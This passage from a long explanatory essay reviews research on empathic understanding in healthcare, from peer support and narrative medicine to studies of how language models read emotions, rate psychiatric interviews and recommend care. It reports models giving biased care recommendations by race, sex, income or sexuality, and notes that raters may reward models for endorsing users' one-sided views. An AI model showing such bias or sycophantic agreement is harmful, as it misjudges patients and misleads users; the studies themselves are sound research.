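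In Quartz's *The science of empathy*, the same researchers warned more broadly that living through poverty or addiction does not guarantee empathy, and noted that many social programmes take advice from people who have done so. The warning is fair when choosing a counsellor, but it is less of an objection to taking advice from such people, because someone doesn't need to be especially kind to know that a clinic's only appointments clash with the school run.

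### Trials of peer support

Participants in the accuracy experiments could not ask the woman on the screen questions. *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* cites research by Eyal and colleagues, which found that asking people about their views made others more accurate, while trying to imagine those views did not. A peer support worker can ask questions and has weeks to correct her mistakes, so whether she helps has to be tested in trials.

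In the most encouraging large trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2018, Johnson and colleagues recruited 441 people in England who were leaving the care of crisis teams, which treat people at home during a mental health emergency. Half were offered up to ten meetings with a peer support worker, who helped them fill in a workbook about warning signs, coping and recovery plans. The other half received the workbook by post. Within a year, 29% of those offered meetings had returned to acute care, compared with 38% of those sent only the workbook, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

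The ENRICH trial, which Gillard and colleagues published in 2022, was larger and found almost no effect. It assigned 590 people leaving psychiatric hospitals in England to usual care, either alone or with a peer support worker who met them before discharge and for up to four months afterwards. Within a year, 47% of those offered a peer and 50% of the others were back in hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the participants had at least one earlier admission in the previous two years, so they may have been harder to help. The workbook may also have given the meetings in the earlier trial a clearer purpose, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

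In 2024 Cooper and colleagues published an umbrella review of 35 earlier reviews, covering 426 studies of peer support in mental health. The results were mixed, and the team rated nearly all the reviews as low or critically low in quality. They found some evidence that peer support improved depression, people's confidence in managing their lives, and their own sense of recovery. Peer workers described low pay, unclear duties and unwelcoming colleagues, any of which could weaken a good programme.

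The evidence on depression was most promising around childbirth. In a 2009 trial by Dennis and colleagues, volunteers who had recovered from postnatal depression telephoned half of 701 Canadian women at high risk of it. Twelve weeks after the birth, 14% of the women offered calls scored above the cut-off for likely depression, compared with 25% of the others. In Hodges's experiment, new mothers were no better than other women at guessing a new mother's individual thoughts. The volunteers may have helped without being especially good at this, by giving frightened women someone to talk to who had felt the same fear.

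UPSIDES, a trial that Puschner and colleagues reported in 2025, tested peer support with 615 people who had severe mental illnesses in Germany, Israel, India, Uganda and Tanzania. The main outcome was social inclusion, which includes having friends and feeling part of a community. Overall social inclusion scores improved clearly only among people who attended at least three sessions. That comparison is weak, because people who keep appointments may already be doing better. But the whole group offered peer support did improve in hope, in empowerment and on two of the three parts of the social inclusion scale.

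### Peers and other helpers in the same job

All these trials compared people who were offered a peer with people who were offered less company. Ten meetings with a friendly person who hadn't been through a similar experience might also have kept some of the English patients out of acute care. To find out what a peer's experience adds, researchers have to compare peers with people who do the same job without that experience.

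A 2013 Cochrane review by Pitt and colleagues found five randomised trials, with 581 patients, that compared peers (former or current users of mental health services) with professionals in the same roles, mostly case management. Patients did about equally well with either group on quality of life, symptoms and satisfaction, but used crisis and emergency services slightly less when peers were involved. The peers also spent more time face to face with clients and less in the office, so that small benefit may have come from how they worked rather than from having used services themselves.

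Addiction treatment has a longer record, because many counsellors have recovered from addiction themselves. In 1984 Aiken and colleagues compared the clients of three kinds of drug counsellor: professionals with degrees, former addicts without degrees, and people with neither a degree nor a history of addiction. Clients of all three made similar progress. Culbreth's 2000 review also found no difference in clients' outcomes between counsellors with and without a history of addiction, although the two groups of counsellors differed in their attitudes and methods. Few of these comparisons were randomised, so if clinics gave the hardest cases to recovered counsellors, the results may understate how effective those counsellors were.

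Many peers had much less formal training than the professionals whose results they matched, so their experience of illness may have made up for the difference. Alternatively, much of the work may depend on patience and reliability, which require neither a degree nor a history of illness. The five trials can't separate these explanations, and with 581 patients in total, they could also have missed a modest advantage for either group.

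Peers seem to gain trust sooner. In 2006 Sells and colleagues reported a trial in which 137 adults with severe mental illness had either a peer or an ordinary case manager. After six months, the peers' clients felt more liked, understood and accepted than the other clients did. After a year, this difference had disappeared. Early trust may still keep someone who distrusts psychiatry from dropping out. A client who expects to be disbelieved may also tell a peer things he wouldn't tell a doctor, which would give the peer better evidence even if she is no better at interpreting it.

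Hope doesn't depend on accuracy. If a nurse tells a man that many people with his diagnosis return to work, he may suspect that she says this to everyone. A peer who has the same diagnosis and a job is harder to dismiss, although she is only one case and her employer hired her partly because she had recovered.

People with experience can also help many people besides their own clients. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists objected to drug trials that barred participants from taking other medicines, because people who were dying would take them anyway and hide it. The researchers could have read patients' feelings correctly and still made this mistake, so a test of empathic accuracy would not have revealed it. The activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with the scientists, and won places on the committees that planned the trials. Some of the activists did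 not have HIV and had learned what participants had to go through by listening to friends who had it.

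## Training clinicians to attend to patients' stories

Unlike the AIDS activists, who could learn from their friends, clinicians mostly have to learn from strangers in short appointments. Many medical and nursing schools now offer training meant to help them do this better. In some courses students read and write stories, while in others they practise conversations or imagine being the patient.

### Narrative medicine

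Rita Charon, a doctor at Columbia University who also has a doctorate in English literature, introduced the term "narrative medicine" in 2000. She means medicine practised with "narrative competence", the ability to take in, interpret and act on other people's stories. *A qualitative study of clinical narrative competence of medical personnel* describes one way of dividing this competence into skills: following a story's structure and metaphors, imagining several interpretations or endings, and tolerating not knowing which is right. The idea has puzzled many doctors, and Morris (2008) opens *Narrative Medicines* with an anonymous joke about a doctor prescribing short stories.

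Charon's main tool is close reading. *The value and benefit of narrative medicine for psychiatric practice* explains that she compares it to how medical students learn to read chest X-rays, by checking each part of the image in turn. A student reading a story asks what kind of text it is, who is telling it, how much the narrator could have known and what the story leaves out. The child psychiatrist who wrote the article listens to parents and children in the same way.

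Charon's other main tool is reflective writing. Its best-known form is the parallel chart, where students write in ordinary language about things that don't belong in the hospital record. She gives the example of a student whose patient is dying of prostate cancer and reminds him of his grandfather, who died of the same disease. The student can't put that in the record, but Charon thinks he needs to write it somewhere. Students read their entries aloud to a small group. Charon comments on how they have written, and does not treat the session as therapy.

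She describes the process as attention, representation and affiliation. The clinician attends to what the patient says and how he says it, then represents it in writing, which may show her something she had noticed without realising it. Affiliation is the bond that can follow with the patient and with the colleagues who hear what she has written. *Development of a checklist to validate the framework of a narrative medicine program* defines affiliation as sharing these reflections with colleagues. If that is all it involves, the patient never learns what the clinician wrote and can't correct it.

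### From a story to the bedside

*A 55-Word Story Narrative Medicine Workshop to Promote Reflective Practice* describes a session in which hospital residents discuss stories of 55 words, write about their own work and share the results. Suppose the group reads this one:

> The last doctor wrote "non-compliant". I list the pills she missed, and she nods at each. She keeps her coat on. A boy in the corner does homework on his knee. I print the list in larger type. At the door she asks whether she can take the morning ones at night, and I say yes and don't ask why.

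The group might begin with the narrator, who describes what he did and learns almost nothing about the patient. Someone notices the coat and wonders whether the woman expected a short visit. Someone else points out that she asks her only question as she is leaving, which is when Meyerend often heard the serious question from her hospice patients. The story doesn't explain why the woman misses her morning pills, so the residents guess that she might work nights or that the pills might make her feel sick.

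They then spend ten minutes writing about a question they failed to ask a patient. One resident describes a man who answered "fine" to everything. When she reads her account aloud, she realises she was holding the door handle while she talked to him.

The next week the resident sees a woman who keeps missing her morning pills, so she sits down and asks what mornings are like. The woman explains that one of the pills makes her need the toilet, and she has a long bus journey to take her son to school. Nobody in the workshop had guessed that. The exercise may have prompted the resident to ask, but she learned the reason from the patient.

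*Lessons in Stories*, an article about training in palliative care for children, argues that people who learn to notice silences and gestures in literature can notice them in patients. This is plausible, but writers usually leave things out on purpose, while a patient may fall silent because she is tired. A reader can also keep misunderstanding a story without being corrected.

Doctors have also used parallel charts outside Charon's classes. *Use of narrative medicine to identify key factors for effective doctor–patient relationships* describes an Italian project that invited 86 specialists to take an online course and then write five charts each about people with severe asthma. The charts could show how the doctors saw their relationships with patients, but the project did not test whether writing the charts helped the patients.

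*Exploring perception and usage of narrative medicine by physician specialty* describes *My Life, My Story*, a US Department of Veterans Affairs project whose staff collect short life stories from patients and add them to the electronic record. Other clinicians can then read these stories, just as they can read an earlier doctor's remark that a patient "insists" she is in pain. The article also reports experts' warnings that narrative medicine may be hard to learn and that doctors who practise it may neglect other parts of care.

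### Trials of empathy training

Most trials have tested broader kinds of empathy training than narrative medicine. *The role of training and education for enhancing empathy among healthcare students* (2025) reviewed 30 randomised trials with 3,486 students, nearly all of them in medicine or nursing. The courses included communication practice, role play, mindfulness and simulated illness. Only four of the trials tested reading or writing stories, and the review did not analyse them separately, so it can't show whether narrative medicine works.

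The researchers could combine results from 20 trials. They expressed the effect as a standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with training − average score without it) / standard deviation of scores

Across all students, the effect size (d) was 0.45, so the average trained student scored higher than about 67% of untrained students. If the standard deviation on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy were ten points, the gain would be 4.5 points, or less than a quarter of a point per statement.

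| Students or measure | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| Nursing students | 0.63 | 0.39 to 0.87 |
| Pharmacy students | 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.84 |
| Medical students | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.29 | −0.05 to 0.63 |

The trials do not show a clear benefit for medical students, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one. Results also varied widely between trials, even within the same profession, so the overall average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular course.

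The overall figure comes from students' ratings of themselves, mostly on the Jefferson scale. Students who have just finished a course on empathy know which answers their teachers hope for. The reviewers judged 18 of the 30 trials to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, partly because students know they are taking a course. Leaving out the high-risk trials did not change the estimate of 0.45. This is mildly reassuring, but the remaining trials also relied on self-ratings by students who knew they were taking a course.

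When other people rated the students, the estimated effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Only five trials used questionnaires designed to record how a patient experiences a clinician, and actors or university staff can fill these in instead of patients. The reviewers collected no data on patients' health. They also did not combine follow-up results, because the trials followed students for different periods and two had trained the comparison group by then. As a result, the review does not show how long any gain lasts.

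Other reviews found similar results. Teding van Berkhout and Malouff combined 18 trials with a wider range of participants and found an effect of 0.51, according to *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care*. Longer courses did not produce significantly larger effects, though 18 trials are too few to rule out a benefit from extra hours. The result would make sense if students were mainly learning which answers to give. *The efficacy of compassion and self-compassion training programs for healthcare university students* (Alcaraz-Córdoba, Alcaraz-Córdoba and colleagues, 2026) also found a positive trend, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

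Self-ratings do not always exaggerate the benefit. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* cites simulation training that had an effect of 0.46 on self-ratings and 1.27 on ratings by independent observers. It also cites a trial in Ethiopian treatment centres whose effects of 0.55 to 0.60 lasted three months, but warns that gains often fade without reinforcement. Three months is also too short to show whether training could offset any decline in empathy during medical school.

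Some of the behaviours patients notice may be easy to teach. In an earlier review, Patel and colleagues listed behaviours that made clinicians seem more empathic to patients, including sitting down, making eye contact and picking up non-verbal cues. A doctor can quickly learn to sit down with her patients, and they may well feel better understood, but she won't know any more about them unless she also listens.

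### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

People often advise clinicians to put themselves in the patient's shoes. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested whether doing this helps people judge others more accurately. They first described some of their tests to 336 people, and about 68% predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would do better.

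In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, spotting fake smiles, or deciding whether someone was lying. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or of a stranger they had just met. Some participants were told to imagine being the other person, while others could use any method. Those told to imagine reported trying harder to take the other person's view, but they were slightly less accurate across all 25 experiments (d = −0.23). The harm was small and inconsistent, and the instruction helped in one experiment on fake smiles, so the evidence that it has no general benefit is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

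Imagining another person's view can make people rely less on their own, but what they rely on instead may be no more accurate, and may be less accurate for couples who mostly agree.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements.

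| Preparation | Exactly right out of 20 | Number they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Wrote about a day as the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked their partners about every statement unsurprisingly predicted their opinions better, since they had heard the answers. More interestingly, they hardly noticed this advantage: everyone greatly overestimated their accuracy, and those who had asked were not significantly more confident in their predictions than those who had only imagined their partners' views. Asking helped only with the statements that couples discussed, because the opinions Eyal and colleagues used were unrelated, so one answer didn't help predict another.

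The five-minute writing task resembles some of the exercises in narrative medicine. A student who writes a page in her patient's voice may come away with a vivid but inaccurate picture of him. But a parallel chart can also record what the patient said and how the student reacted, which doesn't require guessing at the patient's thoughts.

None of the 25 experiments involved illness or suffering, and even the participants without special instructions were trying to work out what someone else thought. A doctor busy with test results may not be thinking about her patient's view at all, so a reminder might help her more than it helped the participants. Eyal and colleagues also cite evidence that taking another person's perspective makes people feel closer to that person and more willing to cooperate. Perspective-taking might therefore make a doctor more willing to ask what her patient thinks,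 although asking is useful only if the patient feels safe enough to answer honestly.

### Patients who don't live their lives as stories

Some critics object to the emphasis on stories itself. Woods (2011), in *The Limits of Narrative*, lists seven dangers or blind spots in how the medical humanities use narrative. One is the assumption that all human beings are "naturally narrative". She draws on the philosopher Galen Strawson, who denied in *Against Narrativity* (2004) both that people typically experience their lives as stories and that they need to do so to live well. Strawson says he knows the facts of his past but has little sense that his present self was there.

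A patient like Strawson might answer "Tell me about your illness" with a list of symptoms. A doctor trained to look for a plot could invent one for him, or decide that he was avoiding something. A listener could make the same mistakes with Bessie K.'s memory of losing her baby if Langer was right that the moment had no past or future for her.

Patients can also feel pressure to tell a particular kind of story. In *Before Narrative*, Wasson describes the "survivor" memoir, in which the ill person is a fighter who stays positive, follows the doctors' instructions and looks forward to winning. People may treat refusing this role as a moral failure. A frightened man who expects to die may talk like a fighter because the staff respond well to it.

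These objections count more against some forms of narrative medicine than others. The prompts in the Italian asthma project followed a plot, so they would tend to produce stories with a beginning, middle and end. Charon's reading drill is more flexible, since one of her examples of what a patient's account might resemble is a lyric poem, which can describe a single moment without telling a story. Doctors do need to know when a pain began and what happened next, but a patient with Strawson's outlook can tell them. Strawson relied mainly on his own experience and that of other writers, so nobody knows how many patients are like him. Even if there are few, a doctor who meets one could make the mistake that worries Woods.

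Sayantani DasGupta, a doctor who has taught narrative medicine at Columbia, raises a different problem in Creative Nonfiction's *A story is like water*, where she writes that some part of another person's story always remains beyond the listener's reach. In 2008 she published an article called "Narrative Humility" in *The Lancet* (listed in Columbia University's *Sayantani DasGupta, MPH, MD*). She took the term partly from Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García, who had argued in 1998 that doctors should approach other cultures with humility instead of expecting to master them.

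A doctor could misuse this idea as an excuse for not trying. She can find out whether a patient wants more morphine by asking him, so it would be false modesty to call his wishes unknowable. She has more reason for humility when she imagines his dread, because she can check her impression only by describing it to him. Greenspan interviewed survivors repeatedly, which gave them the chance to correct him. Similarly, a resident who had written about the woman with the morning pills could read her the page and ask her to correct any misunderstandings.

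## How well language models judge suffering from written accounts

Researchers can check a language model's reading of a person by comparing it with what the person reports. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told complex emotional stories from their own lives. A group of 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, where they could also see the storytellers' faces and hear their voices. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as the students did, for both positive and negative emotions.

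This test of empathic accuracy used the storytellers' own ratings as the standard. A model can't score well on it just by sounding kind, so the result is stronger evidence than most of what follows.

Surprisingly, the students who watched the videos had no advantage. Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can support accurate judgments, and that people may not make full use of them. Another possible explanation is that individual readers' ratings are noisy. A student who is bored or thinking about her own divorce may rate a story a little differently than she would on another day. A model trained on a vast number of texts may come closer to the typical reader's judgment. If readers' errors are independent, averaging four readers' ratings cuts the variance of those errors to a quarter. A model could therefore be more accurate than the average student but less accurate than several students'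 ratings averaged together.

The storytellers had also agreed to talk about their feelings and had finished their stories, so a model reading their transcripts doesn't have to notice that something was left out or ask about it. A good match with the storytellers' ratings is evidence only that the model can recognize feelings.

Social media posts give a reader less information. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 categories, and strangers and language models then labelled the same posts. The models' labels mostly matched the writers' own better than the strangers' labels did, but both models and strangers often got the writers' feelings wrong.

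Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones in these studies. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has released several successors since. Newer models would probably do at least as well on tests like these, but post-training can damage some abilities while improving others, so a newer model could score lower.

### Tests with an answer key

Many other studies give models the tests psychologists use to measure people's emotional abilities. The test-taker reads about a situation and picks the emotion it would most likely cause. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* reports that six models from 2023 to 2025, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, beat the human average on five such tests by a wide margin. The models and the people also tended to do worse on the same questions, which suggests they used similar cues in the wording.

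Williams and Rosman found a similar result with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions on one test correctly, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same as the students. On a second test, about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, all three models got perfect scores. Williams and Rosman write that the models "outperformed humans", but the human scores they list for that test came from children aged five to twelve.

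A test's answer key records what a person would usually feel. Someone who loses a job is usually upset, so "relieved" counts as wrong, even though some people are relieved. A high score therefore shows good knowledge of the typical case. That kind of knowledge helped the Oregon students guess new mothers' thoughts but made them miss the unusual ones.

Williams and Rosman also gave the models a questionnaire about affective empathy. GPT-4o scored 14 and several smaller models scored zero, while groups of psychology undergraduates averaged about 44. These scores mean little because the questionnaire asks people to describe their own feelings, and a model's answers to questions about having feelings depend partly on how its developers post-trained it.

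### Psychiatric interviews

A patient's interview with a psychiatrist is harder to judge than a story because much of what matters may never come up. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) gave o3-mini transcripts of interviews with 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia and asked it to rate 24 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7. o3-mini is an OpenAI model from January 2025, and newer models have since overtaken it.

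The researchers compared the model's ratings with the study's own assessment on the same scale, which an interviewer makes after a long structured conversation. The interviewer bases eleven of the 24 ratings on what the patient describes and the other thirteen on direct observation. The standard was therefore a trained assessor's judgment, not the patient's own rating. If assessors underestimate distress as clinicians underestimate pain, a model that rates distress lower than they do is even further from what the patient would say.

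When the interviewer asked a set of questions about symptoms, the model's total scores averaged 36, close to the true average of 38, but it underestimated anxiety and depression. When the conversation was open-ended, its totals averaged only 28, and it also rated guilt, suspicion and hallucinations too low. Chen and colleagues think the model scored symptoms low when the patient had not mentioned them; a human interviewer can ask about symptoms that a patient doesn't mention.

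Some of the reported figures make the model look more accurate than it was. For a typical symptom, the model came within one point of the assessor in 84% of the structured interviews and 88% of the open ones. The second figure can be higher, even though the model's totals for the open interviews were ten points too low, because most patients had few symptoms. A total of 38 across 24 symptoms is an average of about 1.6 each, so a program that marked every symptom "absent" would usually be within a point. The correlation with the true totals is more informative. It was 0.58 for structured interviews and 0.39 for open ones, so the model's totals accounted for about 34% and 15% of the variation between patients.

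Chen and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with simply copying each patient's previous score, using 153 patients who had more than one visit. Copying gave a typical error of 7.2 points by their measure. The model's error was higher than that when it had only the latest transcript, but fell to 6.3 points when it also had the previous transcript and score.

In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can conduct the psychiatric interview themselves. They turned 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records into simulated patients, each a language model that answers from one person's record. Doctors, trainees and models interviewed these patients, ordered tests, made diagnoses and planned treatment. The table gives some of the results.

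| | Empathy (1–5) | Interviewing (1–5) | Naming the disorder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.22 | 4.25 | 83 |
| Medical trainees | 1.63 | 3.86 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.50 | 3.63 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 3.39 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.09 | 3.48 | 21 |
| MedGemma-4B | 2.16 | 2.57 | 3 |

All eleven models listed in the paper scored higher than the experts for empathy but lower for interviewing and diagnosis. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, had the highest empathy score but hardly ever named the right disorder.

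The empathy scores warrant considerable caution. They came from another language model, which Yang and colleagues trained first on ratings by five large models and then on clinicians' choices between those ratings. It agreed closely with specialists, but it may still have favoured the way models write. Everyone scored in the lower half of the scale. The experts presumably also knew they were typing to a program, which gave them little reason to offer comfort. The diagnosis scores are easier to trust, because Yang and colleagues could check them against the real patients' records. Newer versions of several of these models exist and may have narrowed the gap.

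### High ratings for empathic wording

Most of the enthusiasm about "empathic" AI comes from studies in which people rate replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review published in July 2026, covers eight studies that measured empathy. In the best known, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians rated ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 questions that patients posted on an online forum. They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), replies to 101 Reddit posts by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were rated about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher than replies by people with a background in psychology.

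Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists pairs of answers to real questions. In each pair, one answer was by a therapist and the other by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups found the models' answers clearer and more supportive, and neither was good at telling them from the therapists' answers. Still, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist for support.

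None of this shows that the models identified what the writers felt. Suppose two women each post that their husband has left, and one is devastated while the other is mostly relieved but frightened about the rent. A reply that begins "That sounds incredibly painful" would be wrong about the second woman, but it would probably get good marks in both cases because the rater sees only the post and the reply. Template replies are especially likely to do well in this way, since they suit almost anyone with that kind of trouble.

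People's ratings of a reply also depend on who they think wrote it, which has no effect on the reply's accuracy. Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. According to Steigman (2025), in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, participants found replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them, even if AI had produced the reply.

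Low ratings can be just as misleading. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to support a language model that played someone in trouble. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and personalised coaching from a model helped them do so. A doctor whose reply earns a poor rating may therefore have understood the patient well but written only about the dose and the next appointment.

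Most worryingly, raters can mistake agreement for understanding. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in these studies, reply to 2,991 Reddit posts with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. They distinguished between soothing the person, reframing the situation and endorsing the person's view of it. If a man writes that his brother missed the funeral because he never cared about the family, a reply can say that his hurt makes sense, suggest another reason for the absence, or agree that the brother is heartless.

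Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the "friend" endorsed more and reframed less, while the "therapist" did the reverse. Ordinary raters found the versions about equally helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. A model post-trained on such ratings could be rewarded for agreeing with the man about his brother, even though neither the man nor the model knows why the brother stayed away.

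Models are fairly good at rating empathic wording. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked three experts, a larger group of online workers and three models to assess 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions, such as whether the supporter had given unsolicited advice. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts bigger disagreements more heavily, was 0.58 among the experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. Online workers were less reliable.

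Kumar and colleagues used experts' judgments of the replies' wording as the standard and deliberately left out how well the supporter understood the other person. Nobody could have checked this in 50 of the 200 conversations, because a language model was playing the person in trouble. The experts agreed least on the question closest to understanding, which was whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the writer's experiences and feelings. Their median kappa on it was only 0.29.

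### Pain and treatment by patient group

Clinicians tend to treat pain less in some groups than in others, and models learn from text that clinicians helped to write. Testing a model for the same bias is easier than testing a doctor. Researchers write one case, change only the patient's race, sex or income, and compare the model's answers. Since the medical facts stay the same, the changed detail must have caused any consistent difference.

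The results on pain are mixed. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. In a 2025 study in the journal *Pain*, Young and colleagues took forty real cases of pain, varied the patient's race and sex, and asked GPT-4 and Gemini to rate the pain and recommend treatment. Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or the opioids the models recommended, but Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to rate the same pain as severe.

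Other kinds of care show clearer differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 variations in the patient's background. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, also found that racial and gender biases were common.

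The models in Omar's study showed a somewhat different bias from clinicians. A doctor who doubts a Black patient's pain gives him too little treatment, whereas the models often recommended extra care, which can still be harmful. A gay man with chest pain who is sent for a psychiatric assessment may feel as misjudged as a patient whose doctor writes that he "claims" to be in pain.

Bias can also affect what a model includes in a care plan. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* examined 9,600 nursing care plans that GPT-4 wrote for 96 patient profiles. Their content varied systematically with the patient's background. But emotional support appeared in 99.97% of the plans, so a reader can't tell from its inclusion whether a particular patient needed it.

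### Patients' treatment preferences

Nobody has yet shown that language models predict patients' wishes better than relatives do. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* made this point in June 2026, though it predicts that AI will be more reliable overall. It also claims that relatives do no better than chance, which understates their accuracy of about 68% in the largest review.

There are two main proposals for predicting an unconscious patient's wishes. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first detailed plan for a "patient preference predictor", in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and then predict the patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion. The newer idea is a personalised predictor. Developers would further train a language model on the patient's own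 emails, messages and posts, then ask it what he would want.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary when a patient has left evidence of his wishes and unhelpful when he hasn't. Suppose a man once wrote to his sister, after visiting an uncle on a ventilator, that he never wanted to end up like that. The family don't need the model because they can read the email, including context that a model's summary might lose. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model has to rely on what people like him tend to want, so its answer would sound like him but contain no evidence about him.

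The dilemma seems less serious when the evidence is weak. Twenty years of messages might hold dozens of inconclusive clues about how a man felt about hospitals, dependence and risk. A tired family could not read all the messages, and a model might weigh the clues reasonably well. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the general idea of predicting what patients would want, partly because relatives often judge this inaccurately and find these decisions very stressful.

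Researchers could test how well a model predicts patients' preferences with the method they already use for relatives. The model would need to be more accurate than both the relative and a rule that predicts the most common answer for every patient. Even a successful test would only show that the model can predict what patients want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review suggesting that about 30% of patients later change their preferences in unpredictable ways.

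### What text carries about feelings and bodies

Some parts of what people know about a concept are easier to learn from text than others. Xu and colleagues (2025; an early version appeared in 2023 as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*) asked language models to rate thousands of words that people had rated in existing surveys, then measured how closely the models' ratings matched people's. Some ratings were of how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, and others were of how much people experience it through sight, touch, sensations inside the body or movement of a particular body part.

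Models trained only on text came close to people on emotion and on how easy a thing is to picture. They did worse on the senses and worst on movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual features. The tested models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and many current ones are trained on images as well as text.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites research in which people drew more on sensations inside the body to describe emotions than to describe other abstract ideas. A model might therefore agree with people about how unpleasant dread is, but less about the tight chest or turning stomach that can come with it. *The Grounding Gap* also repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, this time with 21 newer models, and still found a large, consistent gap between models and people in how they tie abstract concepts to experience.

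Text carries more information about the senses than one might expect. *The Grounding Gap* cites Abdou and colleagues, who found that models recover some of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. Its researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, inner states and social life. Colour-blind people in Collins's experiments had learned a similar amount about colour from hearing other people talk.

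### Emotions inside the model

All the tests so far assess a model's output. In *From Encoding to Generation* (October 2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West looked for the user's emotion in the numbers a model computes while it processes a message. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about three billion parameters that is far weaker than current leading systems.

Bollepally and colleagues gave a language model 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. One "devastated" example reads "Passing of my mother." The model processes text in 28 successive layers, each of which produces new lists of numbers. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the emotion from these numbers. They then tested the probes on descriptions they had held back from training.

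The best probe, at the eleventh layer, named the right emotion 63.6% of the time. A classifier that only weighs which words appear in the description was right 54.6% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than the 10% expected from guessing. So most of the probe's success could have come from the vocabulary, and the model's processing added about nine percentage points.

Next, the researchers asked the model for short replies to 200 messages and measured how strongly the user's emotion showed up in the same kind of numbers for each reply. Average similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most for anger and least for gratitude and hope. "Devastated" was never the strongest emotion in the replies to devastated users.

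Bollepally and colleagues interpret this as the response carrying over only part of the emotion. But a good reply to a furious man shouldn't sound furious, so a thoughtful friend's reply would probably lose some of the emotion too. The researchers call a fitting response "affective empathy", which is a much looser use of the term than sharing a feeling. Their probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, someone would have to alter the numbers inside the model that represent grief and see whether the reply to "Passing of my mother" changes.

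## Where model training resembles professional listening and where it differs

Language models can match students at judging a storyteller's emotions, but they learn to do this without meeting anyone, while nurses, doctors and oral historians learn from people who can respond to them. The last column of the table uses evidence from these professions to estimate the problems each difference causes for a model or helps it avoid.

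| | Professional | Language model | Likely cost or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Hundreds or thousands in a career | More than anyone could read | Helps with rare conditions, adds little about the typical case |
| Spoken to or overhearing | People address her, and edit what they say | Overhears in training; users address it later | Spares some editing, costs what people say only to someone they trust |
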